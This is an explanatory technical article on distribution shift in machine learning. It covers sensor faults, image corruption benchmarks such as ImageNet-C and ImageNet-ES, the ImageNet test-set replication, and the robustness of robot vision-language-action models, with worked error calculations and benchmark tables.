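# Why test data differ from training data: sensor noise, lighting, wear and adversarial perturbations

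## Why more training data does not remove the mismatch

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. The model learns from examples, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them or sensor readings labeled with the gas that caused them. Developers usually hold back part of the same collection, test the finished model on it, and report the resulting accuracy. In use, the inputs may come from a different camera, or from the same camera with a worn lens, at dusk or in fog. Occasionally, someone deliberately alters an input by an amount too small to see to make the model fail (an adversarial perturbation). Accuracy under these conditions is often lower than the reported figure, sometimes only slightly and sometimes by enough to make the model useless.

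Statisticians have long studied mismatches between training and test data, and *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, brought together much of the early work. Amos Storkey begins the opening chapter with a camera company that developed recognition software for its own cameras and now wants to sell it for use on others. The company has to decide whether the differences between the cameras matter. Taking more training pictures with the original camera would reduce errors that come from having too few pictures, but it would do nothing about the differences between the cameras.

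### Average error under one distribution

Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The training distribution, P, is the probability distribution from which the training examples come: it fixes how often each pair (x, y) turns up. The deployment distribution, Q, does the same for the pairs that occur in use. Any difference between P and Q counts as distribution shift. A model f maps each input to an answer, and its risk is its expected error under a given distribution:

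R_P(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for a pair (x, y) from P

Nobody can compute the risk R_P(f) exactly, because nobody has all of P. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, describes the usual substitute, which is to minimise the average error on the n training examples in the hope that this also makes the risk small. This is reasonable when n is large, since the average over many independent examples approaches the true expectation. Testing on fresh examples from P also estimates R_P(f). However, both steps are informative about performance in use only if P and Q are the same distribution, which standard methods simply assume.

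Suppose a sensor has to tell apart two equally common classes. Its readings average −1 for class A and +1 for class B, and within each class they follow a bell curve with standard deviation 0.5. The best rule is a threshold at 0, with everything above it assigned to B. A class A reading has to be more than two standard deviations above its average to cross that threshold, which happens 2.3% of the time. Class B readings fall below the threshold equally often, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.3%.

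Suppose training sets the threshold from data, placing it halfway between the average A reading and the average B reading. With ten readings of each class, the threshold typically misses 0 by about 0.1, and the expected error is about 0.3 percentage points above the minimum. With a thousand readings of each class, the excess is about 0.003 points. In the large-sample limit, where the model has unlimited data from P, the threshold sits exactly at 0.

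Let f_n be the model after n examples and f_∞ the model in the large-sample limit. The error in use splits into

R_Q(f_n) = R_P(f_∞) + [R_Q(f_∞) − R_P(f_∞)] + [R_Q(f_n) − R_Q(f_∞)]

The bracket that contains f_n is the extra error from training on a finite sample, and it goes to zero as n grows. The bracket before it compares one fixed model on two distributions. It does not depend on n, so its value is the same whether the developers train on a thousand examples or a billion.

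### Two faults in the same sensor

If the sensor then develops a constant offset that makes every reading 0.5 too high, class A readings average around −0.5 and class B readings around +1.5. The threshold at 0 is now only one standard deviation above the class A average, so 15.9% of class A readings cross it. It is three standard deviations below the class B average, so the error for class B falls to 0.1%. The average error across the two classes is 8.0%. A threshold estimated from ten training readings per class would have given about 8.3%, so even unlimited data from P would lower the error by only about 0.3 percentage points.

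Moving the threshold to 0.5 brings the error under Q from 8.0% back down to 2.3%. The 5.7-point difference is recoverable loss, meaning extra error under Q that refitting the model to Q would remove.

If the averages instead return to −1 and +1 and the noise doubles, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0, the threshold at 0 is one standard deviation from each average and the error is 15.9% for both classes. Moving the threshold in either direction adds more error on one class than it removes from the other, and no other rule does better, because the readings from the two classes overlap. The additional 13.6 points are information loss, which is extra error under Q that no model could avoid.

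Both faults together give an error of 18.8% at the old threshold and 15.9% at the best one. Of the total increase, 2.9 points are then recoverable and 13.6 are not. In general, with m_P and m_Q for the lowest error that any rule can reach under each distribution,

R_Q(f_∞) − m_P = [R_Q(f_∞) − m_Q] + [m_Q − m_P]

where the bracket with the model in it is the recoverable loss and the other is the information loss. An engineer who wants to repair the system needs to know the two sizes. Labelled readings from the faulty sensor can remove the recoverable part, whereas the information loss calls for a better sensor or a second one.

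### Which readings occur, and what a reading means

A distribution over pairs of inputs and answers combines how often each input occurs with how likely each answer is given the input. Statisticians call a change in the first but not the second covariate shift ("covariate" is their word for an input variable). In the sensor example, suppose another device handles the clear cases first and passes on only readings between −0.25 and +0.25. Each answer is still as likely as before for a reading of 0.1, but the error rises to 27.3% because only hard cases remain. The best threshold is still 0, so refitting would not reduce the error.

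The offset is a different kind of mismatch because it changes the correct answer for some readings. Under P, a reading x comes from class B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−8x)), which is 88% for x = 0.25. After the offset, the same formula applies to x − 0.5, so the probability that a reading of 0.25 comes from B is 12%. More examples from P would not correct this, because they all follow the old formula. Doubling the noise also changes the probability of B at 0.25, from 88% to 62%, but B remains the more likely class, so the old threshold is still correct.

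Storkey treats changes in measurement as a separate category, domain shift. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, likewise list changes in measurement error among the causes of an altered relation between input and answer. In practice, an offset is easy to mistake for covariate shift because it also changes which readings occur. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in average error into a covariate term and an outcome term. For the offset, changing only how often each reading occurs, while keeping its old meaning, raises the error from 2.3% to 4.3%, because more readings fall near 0, where the two classes were always hard to separate. Changing the meaning as well raises the error to 8.0%. The method therefore assigns 2.0 points to covariate shift even though a single instrument fault caused the whole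 increase, so its terms measure contributions to the error without identifying the causes.

### When unlimited data from P are enough

A model trained on P can also be the best model for Q, but only if the relation of input to answer is unchanged, P covers every input that Q produces, and the model class (the set of rules from which training can choose) contains the right rule. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gave the classical result. Under covariate shift, ordinary maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable, is optimal in the large-sample limit if the model class is correct. If the class is wrong, it is better to weight each training example by the ratio of its probability density under Q to that under P.

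If we fit a straight line to a curved relation, for example, the best line for inputs common in P is a poor fit for those common in Q, and more data from P only estimate the same line more precisely. The weights shift the fit towards the inputs common in Q. Storkey objects that they are more a computational convenience than a principle of modelling, because a model class rich enough to follow the curve would not need them. The weights also cannot help where P has no data, because the ratio is then infinite. *Lecture 3* (Feng and Tian, 2024), part of a short course on transfer learning, describes this problem as not fixable in general.

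Shimodaira's theorem concerned the limit, and compared maximum likelihood only with weighted versions of itself. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended it to finite samples and to all competing methods. For a broad family of correct parametric models, the excess error under Q shrinks in proportion to

Tr(I_Q · I_P⁻¹) / n

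Here I_P and I_Q are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data from each distribution determine the parameters, and Tr sums the diagonal entries of the product. The inverse of I_P represents the uncertainty that the training data leave in the parameters, and I_Q represents how much that uncertainty matters when the model is used. No method that has only data from P can beat this rate by more than a constant factor.

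Their theorem does not require the density ratio to be bounded, which weakens the requirement that training data cover the deployment conditions. If a relation is known to be a straight line, measurements between 0 and 10 degrees determine its value at 30, but that knowledge has to come from outside the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a short argument that such knowledge is necessary. Two deployment problems can agree wherever P has examples but have different correct answers in a region that only Q reaches. The training data are identical for both, so training cannot distinguish them, and no method can guarantee low error on both. The textbook chapter gives a more extreme case, in which the pictures stay the same but every "cat" becomes a "dog", so the inputs alone would give no sign of the change.

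Theorists have also bounded the damage when the conditions hold only in part. Let h be the single rule in the model class with the lowest combined error on P and Q, and let λ be that combined error. Let d be the largest difference between P and Q in how often any two rules of the class disagree. Then

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d + λ

The proof compares f with h. Under Q, the error of f is at most the error of h plus the rate at which f and h disagree. This disagreement rate is at most d higher under Q than under P. Under P, f and h can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

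More data from P can lower R_P(f) but does not change d or λ. If λ is large, no rule does well on both distributions, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that there is then no hope of finding a good rule for Q by training on P alone. For the sensor with the offset, the best compromise is a threshold at 0.25, with an error of about 3.7% on each distribution, so λ is 7.3%. Adding the original 2.3% error gives 9.6% before d is included, which already exceeds the true error of 8.0%. Bounds of this kind are often loose. In the seminar notes *Robustness in train and test time*, Vepakomma warns that bounds based on general distances between distributions, such as the earth mover's or Wasserstein distance, can be nearly vacuous. For example, photos of dogs in a forest and photos of dogs on a road differ in so many unimportant pixels that the distance is huge.

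### Why physical equipment seldom meets the conditions

Anything that affects how a measurement is made can change what the recorded number means. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of traffic-camera lenses, which degrade with weather and dirt. Similarly, the chemical sensors in a gas detector respond differently as they age. Ageing hardware is therefore most likely to break the condition that the relation between input and answer stays the same, and data from the unworn device cannot check whether that condition still holds.

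Training data can also miss more ordinary cases. The textbook describes a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face filled the frame, because the training set had none. It also describes a start-up that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease that affects older men. The company had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it used students as the healthy group. A model could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, and adding more students would not have made it a test for the disease.

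A third case from the same chapter comes close to the large-sample limit. A company trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on pictures from a game engine, which can produce as many labelled examples as anyone wants. The detector worked very well on test pictures from the engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector had learned to rely on it. More pictures from the engine would not have fixed this, because they would have had the same texture.

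Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so large and flexible that the rules they can represent nearly always include something close to the right one. That is plausible, but it makes coverage more important. A model flexible enough to represent the right roadside rule can also represent the texture rule, and the two give the same answer on every picture the engine can draw, so only a picture with a different texture could distinguish them.

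Real shifts usually mix these failures. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and for 61% in Maryland. Their method divides such a drop into three parts by comparing the two populations only on the kinds of people found in both. If Maryland has more of the people who were already hard to predict, the developers can reweight the West Virginia data. If the same kind of person has a different chance of employment in Maryland, they need new labels from there or additional input variables that explain the difference. If Maryland has kinds of people that West Virginia lacks, they need a targeted survey of those people. Only reweighting requires no new labels, but the developers still need to know what kinds of people live in Maryland.

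### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

In all these cases P and Q differ in some way that is obvious afterwards. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to make the two distributions equal and measured how far they fell short. ImageNet is one of the most widely used collections of labelled photographs. Its makers gathered candidate pictures from sites such as Flickr and paid online workers to mark the ones that showed a given object. Recht's team took new pictures from Flickr from a similar period, gave workers the same instructions and assembled 10,000 new test images. They then tested models from a decade of research on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points; the best model on the original images went from 82.9% to 72.2%. A year earlier, the group had done the same with CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures,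 and reported drops of 4% to 10% in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018).

Chance could not explain the ImageNet result, because the sampling error with 10,000 images is about one point either way. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, which is evidence against overuse of the old test set. If years of tuning had produced models that suited those images in particular, newer models should have lost more. Each point of accuracy gained on the old set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The paper concedes that overuse could still have lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount. It favors a difference between the distributions as the explanation and gives direct evidence that a slight difference could be enough. Its three test sets came from the same pool of Flickr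 pictures and differed only in the rule for using each picture's selection frequency, the share of workers who marked it as showing the object.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

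All the pictures were correctly labeled, and the choice of rule alone changed average accuracy by 14 points. Yet the matched set, which supplied the main reported figure, had almost the same average frequency as the original images (0.71 in the team's measurement), so it should have been no harder.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces the reason to how the pictures were matched. Only about ten workers had judged each picture, so every measured frequency contained noise. The raw Flickr pool holds many unclear pictures, while ImageNet's pictures had already passed one filter. A high measured frequency is therefore more likely to be due to luck for a raw picture than for an ImageNet picture with the same frequency. The paper compares this with a pile of fair coins and a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin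 is flipped ten times, a few fair ones will show ten heads and match the rigged coins' record, even though they are still fair.

In the paper's simple model of the effect, the new set is a blend of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. With ten workers per picture and the paper's example settings, about 29% of the blend comes from the pool. That share depends on the number of workers per picture, not on the number of pictures, so a replication with a million pictures would have had the same bias.

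They then asked 40 workers about each picture. The original images now averaged a selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, so the new set was harder after all. Correcting for this directly reduced the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard bias correction reduced it to 4.6, and a fuller statistical model of the noise to 3.6 (± 1.5). The slope also fell from 1.1 to 1.01, too close to 1 to support the finding that newer models lose less. Some of the remaining gap may also be bias, because the correction ignores that some workers mark pictures more readily than others, and because two successive groups of workers have approved the original images but only one has approved the new ones.

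Given the reply, 3.6 points is a better estimate than 11 to 14 of how much accuracy models lose on new pictures of equal difficulty. But the models did lose 11 to 14 points on the new set, and about 8 of those points came from a difference between P and Q that a careful team introduced while trying to avoid any. It is unclear how much of the loss a better model could have avoided. People disagree about pictures with a low selection frequency, so those pictures may lack some of the information needed to label them. On CIFAR-10, though, Recht and colleagues found no significant change in human accuracy between the old images and the new ones that were hardest for models, which suggests that a better model could have avoided some of the loss, at least on that dataset.

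## Noise, blur and lighting changes added by computer

It took a second team to explain how the rebuilt ImageNet test set differed from the original. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by using a computer to degrade pictures that are already labelled, because they then know exactly how Q differs from P. Most of these changes imitate something that happens in a real camera, and noise is the most basic example.

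### Where image noise comes from

Light reaches a camera sensor as separate photons, which arrive at random moments. If a pixel collects N photons on average during an exposure, the count varies between exposures with a standard deviation of √N. This is 100 for 10,000 photons, or 1% of the signal, and 10 for 100 photons, or 10%, so noise makes up a larger share of the signal in dim light. Brightening the picture does not help, since this multiplies the signal and the noise by the same factor.

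Suppose an object is 5% brighter than its background. At 10,000 photons per pixel, the difference is 500 photons, five times the noise. At 100 photons per pixel, it is 5 photons, only half the noise, so a single pixel gives little indication of whether the object is there. Averaging over 100 neighbouring pixels reduces the noise to a tenth and makes the object visible again, but any detail smaller than the averaged patch is lost, and retraining cannot recover it.

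The sensor's electronics also add noise when they read out the pixels. This read-out noise does not depend on the amount of light, so it matters most in the dark. If its standard deviation is equivalent to r photons, the total noise at N photons is √(N + r²). With r = 5, the total at 10,000 photons is still about 1% of the signal, but at 10 photons the read-out noise raises it from 32% to 59%. Defective pixels that read too bright by a fixed amount are easier to correct, because the error is the same in every picture and software can measure it once and subtract it.

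### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a standard test built from effects such as noise, blur and lighting changes. It applies 15 corruptions, meaning changes made without regard to the model, to the ImageNet validation pictures. Each corruption has five severities, which gives 75 damaged versions of the test set.

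| Group | Corruptions | Examples of what they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | low light, photon counts, bit errors |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | poor focus, a moving camera |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | ice on the lens, changing daylight |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | enlarged low-resolution images, file compression |

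To draw an example from Q, one draws a labeled picture from P and applies a random corruption at a random severity, leaving the label unchanged. Every corruption counts equally, although fog and snow occur at very different rates in a desert and in Norway. The test also applies only one corruption at a time, whereas a photo of a dim scene has both low brightness and photon noise. A score on ImageNet-C is therefore useful for comparing models but does not predict a model's error on images from a particular camera.

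Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score divides each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of pictures that model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [E(AlexNet, c, 1) + … + E(AlexNet, c, 5)]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

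When the test was new, ResNet-50, then a standard network, scored 76.7, better than AlexNet. It did best on brightness (57) and worst on frosted-glass blur (89). But ResNet-50 also made far fewer errors on undamaged pictures, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added a relative score, which subtracts each model's error on clean pictures before dividing. If a corruption raised AlexNet's error from 43.5% to 80% and ResNet-50's from 23.9% to 62%, the ordinary ratio would be 62/80, or 78%. The relative ratio would use only the increases, 38.1 and 36.5 points, giving 104%. ResNet-50's actual relative score was 105.0, so corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's.

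In the same study, DenseNet-121 misclassified 25.6% of clean pictures, more than ResNet-50, but had a lower mCE, 73.4. ResNeXt-101, a much larger network, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative score of 80.1. Accuracy and robustness to corruption mostly improved together, but accuracy alone did not determine robustness.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Newer models have improved on these results. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6 for a model with seven billion parameters, against 22.7 for PEcore, 24.1 for the earlier DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. Corruption used to increase a good network's error by a larger factor than AlexNet's, but it increases DINOv3's by a smaller factor. DINOv3's error on clean pictures is 11.6%, which is 27% of AlexNet's, and its error on corrupted pictures averages 20% of AlexNet's. For ResNet-50 the figures were 55% and 77%.

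Besides better design, the newer models may have benefited from taking larger images as input and from learning their features on huge collections of pictures before a simple classifier is trained on top of them with ImageNet. Those collections probably contain many blurred, dark and heavily compressed photographs, in which case P already covers part of what ImageNet-C tests. Accuracy on clean pictures alone does not explain the differences in mCE, since PEcore and SigLIP 2 have nearly the same clean accuracy, 89.3% and 89.1%, but are 7 points apart in mCE.

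No model can score zero because some of the damage is too severe. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to study the internal representations of image models, leaves out the fifth severity level because damage at that level often hides the object. It also reports that the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used model that links images with text, drops visibly from the third severity level of Gaussian noise onwards.

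Ordinary image damage can still matter when a model has a low error score on ImageNet-C. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of common edits, such as JPEG compression and changes of brightness. They measured how much each edit altered the embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a picture, and judged the models generally not robust. An embedding can change without changing the predicted class, but the team also found lower accuracy in classification and other uses.

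*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) adapts the mCE to models that answer questions about pictures, and extends the list to 49 corruptions. These models can answer some questions from the wording alone, so the benchmark adds a measure that compares the loss from a corruption with the benefit the model had gained from the picture. On one set of questions, a strong elastic distortion scored 53.8% on this measure. Flipping the picture top to bottom scored 22.1%, although a flip removes no information.

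### Training on damaged pictures

Developers can also corrupt the training pictures, which is a form of augmentation. The original labels still apply, and P becomes a mixture of clean and corrupted pictures. This can remove most of the recoverable loss if the corruption in use is of the same kind. The effect is less clear when the corruption is of another kind.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people and neural networks on distorted pictures from 16 everyday categories, such as dogs, cars and chairs. In a laboratory, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose a category. Networks trained on ordinary pictures did about as well as people when the colour was removed, but worse under most other distortions, including noise and blur. Networks trained from scratch on a single distortion consistently beat people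 on that distortion, often by a large margin.

The extra training helped slightly on a few other distortions and did harm on others. The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other. One plausible reason is that a network can learn to handle salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring pure black and white pixels and relying on the unchanged ones, which doesn't work when noise alters every pixel.

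Training on a variety of distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on eight distortions together, leaving out one of the two types of noise. The networks did well on all eight but reached only 11–14% accuracy on the noise left out. A network trained on that noise got more than 70%, so most of the lost accuracy could be recovered, but only by training on the right examples. The uniform-noise pictures were also grey and low in contrast, which made that test harder, though the eight distortions included both changes separately.

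In a more encouraging result, Hendrycks and Dietterich report that ResNet-50's mCE fell from 76.7 to 69.3 when its training set also included pictures repainted in other artistic styles. None of the 15 corruptions is a repainting, so some of the benefit must have carried over to kinds of damage that the repainting did not include. The repainting was meant to make texture a less reliable cue and push the network towards using shape, which would help against any damage that spoils texture. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping when the networks that resist one also tend to resist the other. Augmentation should carry over best between overlapping corruptions, but the two kinds of noise suggest that overlap can't be judged reliably by eye.

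Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the test corruptions, because doing so would make a model look more robust than it is, and supplied four extra corruptions for use during development. Researchers have since added new test sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) proposes a training method for corruption robustness and evaluates it on ImageNet-C, a set of 10 newer corruptions, and another 12 that take the scene's three-dimensional layout into account.

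### From pictures to robot arms

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, applied the same method to vision-language-action models. These take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", and output movements for a robot. The starting point was LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm on which the best models succeed more than 95% of the time. The team varied seven factors, one at a time:

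- the camera's distance (up to twice the original), position and direction
- the arm's starting pose
- sensor noise, including jitter and blur
- the colour, direction and highlights of the light, and whether objects cast shadows
- the layout of objects, by adding distractors or moving the target
- the wording of the instruction
- the textures of the table and the background

The first tests covered ten models, including three versions of OpenVLA-OFT, an openly available model. The standard version received images from a fixed camera and a camera on the robot's wrist, while the second received them only from the fixed camera. The third was a single model trained on all four groups of LIBERO tasks.

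| Factor changed | Average drop, ten models (points) | OpenVLA-OFT, both cameras (97.1% originally) | OpenVLA-OFT, fixed camera only (95.3% originally) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 59.7% | 16.8% |
| Arm's starting pose | 60 | 37.2% | 43.7% |
| Sensor noise | 40 | 76.7% | 51.4% |
| Object layout | 30 | 77.1% | 72.3% |
| Light | 30 | 85.8% | 68.2% |
| Instruction wording | 25 | 81.5% | 73.2% |
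| Background | 23 | 92.4% | 92.5% |

Moving the camera makes the picture unfamiliar and also changes where objects are relative to the arm when they appear at a given point in the image. If an object appears in the middle of the image, the movement that used to be correct for that position now misses. The effect resembles the constant offset in the sensor example. A wrist camera moves with the hand and still shows the object from close up, which may be why it protects so well against a displaced fixed camera and changes in lighting. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the fixed camera's image, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. With both images black, success fell to nearly zero.

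Rewording the instructions reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success only slightly, largely because the model ignored them. On one group of tasks, it did about as well with no instruction at all. When the instruction named a new target, such as tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup used in training, the model tended to carry on with the original task, and its success rate fell to nearly zero.

Combined changes reduced success more than their separate effects would predict. If a change in light alone preserves 90% of the successes and noise alone preserves 80%, independent effects would together preserve 72%. The team tested pairs drawn from six factors, with 2,000 trials for each condition, and consistently found that fewer successes were preserved than this calculation predicts. Tests that apply one corruption at a time may therefore underestimate the loss in a scene that is both dark and noisy.

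The team used these experiments to build a benchmark of 10,030 tasks and a set of more than 20,000 successful demonstrations under changed conditions. Further training on the demonstrations raised the overall success rate of the OpenVLA-OFT version trained on all four groups of tasks from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, so most of the loss caused by changing the camera was recoverable. Success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

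### How one wrong movement changes the next input

Unlike a classifier's mistake, a robot's mistake affects the next image, because that image shows the scene after the movement. Suppose a shifted camera causes the gripper to stop two centimetres to the left of a bowl. The next image shows the gripper beside the bowl, a position that may rarely occur in demonstrations where every grasp succeeded. The model is then less likely to choose a good movement, and a poor one may push the bowl away and produce an image even less like the training data. Q therefore depends on the model as well as on the camera and the light.

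Small increases in the rate of mistakes can greatly reduce how many attempts a robot completes. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in attempts of at most 220 time steps. The models chose their actions ten steps at a time, which allowed 22 decisions per attempt. If each decision carried a 1% risk of an unrecoverable mistake, a robot would complete 80% of attempts with 22 decisions. At a 3% risk, it would complete 51%. A robot that can correct its mistakes does better.

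Whether a robot can correct errors in its movements depends partly on how its model expresses a movement. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rotated the direction in which the arm carried out its commands, as happens when the calibration between camera and arm drifts. X-VLA, which outputs the position the hand should reach, succeeded in 96.8% of attempts, against 97.6% normally. The other seven models tested on all the tasks succeeded in between 46% and 78%. One hypothesis is that a fixed target allows the robot to reduce the remaining error at each step, whereas errors in relative commands ("two centimetres to the left") can accumulate. X-VLA had no general advantage, since turning the fixed camera reduced its success rate to 32.9%.

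### Robot models in 2026

Newer models do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 80.0% success over all 10,030 tasks for a model trained only on the original tasks, on which it scores 96.8%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 87.8%, against 98.2% on the original tasks. It also succeeds in 96.2% of attempts with a changed starting pose, while none of the ten 2025 models succeeded in more than about half. The loss from a changed starting pose was apparently recoverable too, although the 2025 demonstrations had recovered little of it.

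Changing the camera still does more harm than changing the light. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six models averaged 58.3% with a changed camera and 60.4% with a changed robot, while changes in light did little harm. For the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), changes in light lowered success by 1.6 points and sensor noise lowered it by 0.5, but moving the camera reduced it to 9.8%.

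Chen and colleagues tested a wider range of faults, 22 in all, and success rates fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Blocking part of the view did the most damage on average, cutting success rates to a third of their original level. Under motion blur, one model kept 69% of its original success rate and another kept 2%. For some models, the effect depended heavily on the strength of the blur. The widely used model π0.5 kept 67% of its success rate under mild blur, 36% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur, so conclusions about its robustness would depend on which severity was tested.

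The two benchmarks give different results for errors in the arm's reported position. Chen and colleagues found that noise in the hand's reported pose cut every model's success rate by about half or more. Cui and colleagues found no overall effect (93.1% against 93.2%) and concluded that the models locate the arm mainly from camera images. Both studies tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the noise or the way each team added it may account for the difference.

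Cui and colleagues also varied other hardware properties, including worn gripper pads and how strongly the arm carries out commands. Across eight models, success fell from 93% to 77% at the middle of five severities and to 51% at the highest. One of the eight was a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further on the changes in LIBERO-Plus, and comparing it with the version without that training directly tests whether augmentation carries over. When the fixed camera was moved to a new position, the extra training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7%. When the command direction was rotated, which leaves the camera image unchanged, the two versions scored 67.3% and 66.3%.

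## The same pictures photographed under different light and camera settings

ImageNet-C and the simulated robot tasks change images with software. In a real camera, much of the change happens while the sensor is collecting light, and software may imitate that poorly. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) measured the effect directly by photographing pictures with known labels under many combinations of lighting and camera settings. They called the resulting dataset ImageNet-ES, for "environment and sensor".

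### A camera and a screen in a dark room

The team took 2,000 pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and displayed them one at a time on a large screen in a completely dark room. A computer-controlled camera photographed each picture with two ceiling lamps on and then off. Under each lighting condition, it took five shots with automatic exposure and one with each of a set of manual settings. There were 64 combinations of manual settings for the 1,000 development pictures and 27 other combinations for the 1,000 test pictures, for a total of 202,000 photographs.

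The manual settings were shutter speed, aperture and ISO. Shutter speed, the time for which light reaches the sensor, ranged from 1/1000 to 1/4 of a second in the test grid, a factor of 250. A longer exposure gives a brighter picture but blurs anything that moves. Aperture is the size of the lens opening. The widest in the test grid (f/5) lets in about ten times as much light as the narrowest (f/16), but keeps a smaller range of distances in focus. ISO determines how strongly the camera amplifies the signal. Going from ISO 250 to ISO 16000 makes the picture 64 times brighter without collecting more light, so the noise grows along with the signal.

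Shutter speed and aperture together varied the light by a factor of about 2,600, and ISO multiplied the brightness further. Some photographs therefore lost nearly all visible detail. The subject was a still, flat screen, so motion blur and depth of focus should have mattered much less than brightness and noise.

The team kept the content the same by displaying the same picture each time and cropping every photograph to the area the picture occupied. Three people then compared all the photographs of each picture with the original. A photograph of a displayed dog keeps the label "dog" at every setting, even if it is too dark to show the dog. An error on such a dark photograph is due to lost information.

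### Accuracy by model and setting

The team tested eleven trained models, five of which appear here.

| Model (parameters) | Original pictures | Automatic exposure | Average of all manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (26 million) | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (5 million) | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B (88 million) | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
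| OpenCLIP-h (632 million) | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g (1.1 billion) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The best setting is the one that gave the highest accuracy on the test photographs, so an engineer who had to choose a setting in advance might do worse. Displaying a picture and photographing it again at this setting lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 6 points and did not lower OpenCLIP-h's, so the screen itself cannot explain the large losses in the other columns.

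The accuracy gap between automatic exposure and the best setting ranged from 9.9 points for DINOv2-g to 47.9 for ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting did better than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure, although OpenCLIP-h has about 120 times as many parameters. Manufacturers design automatic exposure to please human viewers, and Baek and colleagues found that models often do best on different photographs from the ones people prefer. Some settings that gave high accuracy produced pictures so light that people had trouble recognising the object, while some of the worst settings for the model produced pictures in which people could recognise it more easily.

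Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure and by up to 18.2 points with a fixed manual setting. A manual setting that works well in one room may therefore not work in another.

### Training on the photographs

The team trained ResNet-50 further on the 1,000 development pictures to find out how much of the loss training could recover. In some runs they replaced half of these pictures with photographs from ImageNet-ES, leaving out the most distorted ones. In others they added strong augmentation with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distort training pictures in software.

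| Further training | Original pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES, manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With strong digital augmentation | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| With photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| With both | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

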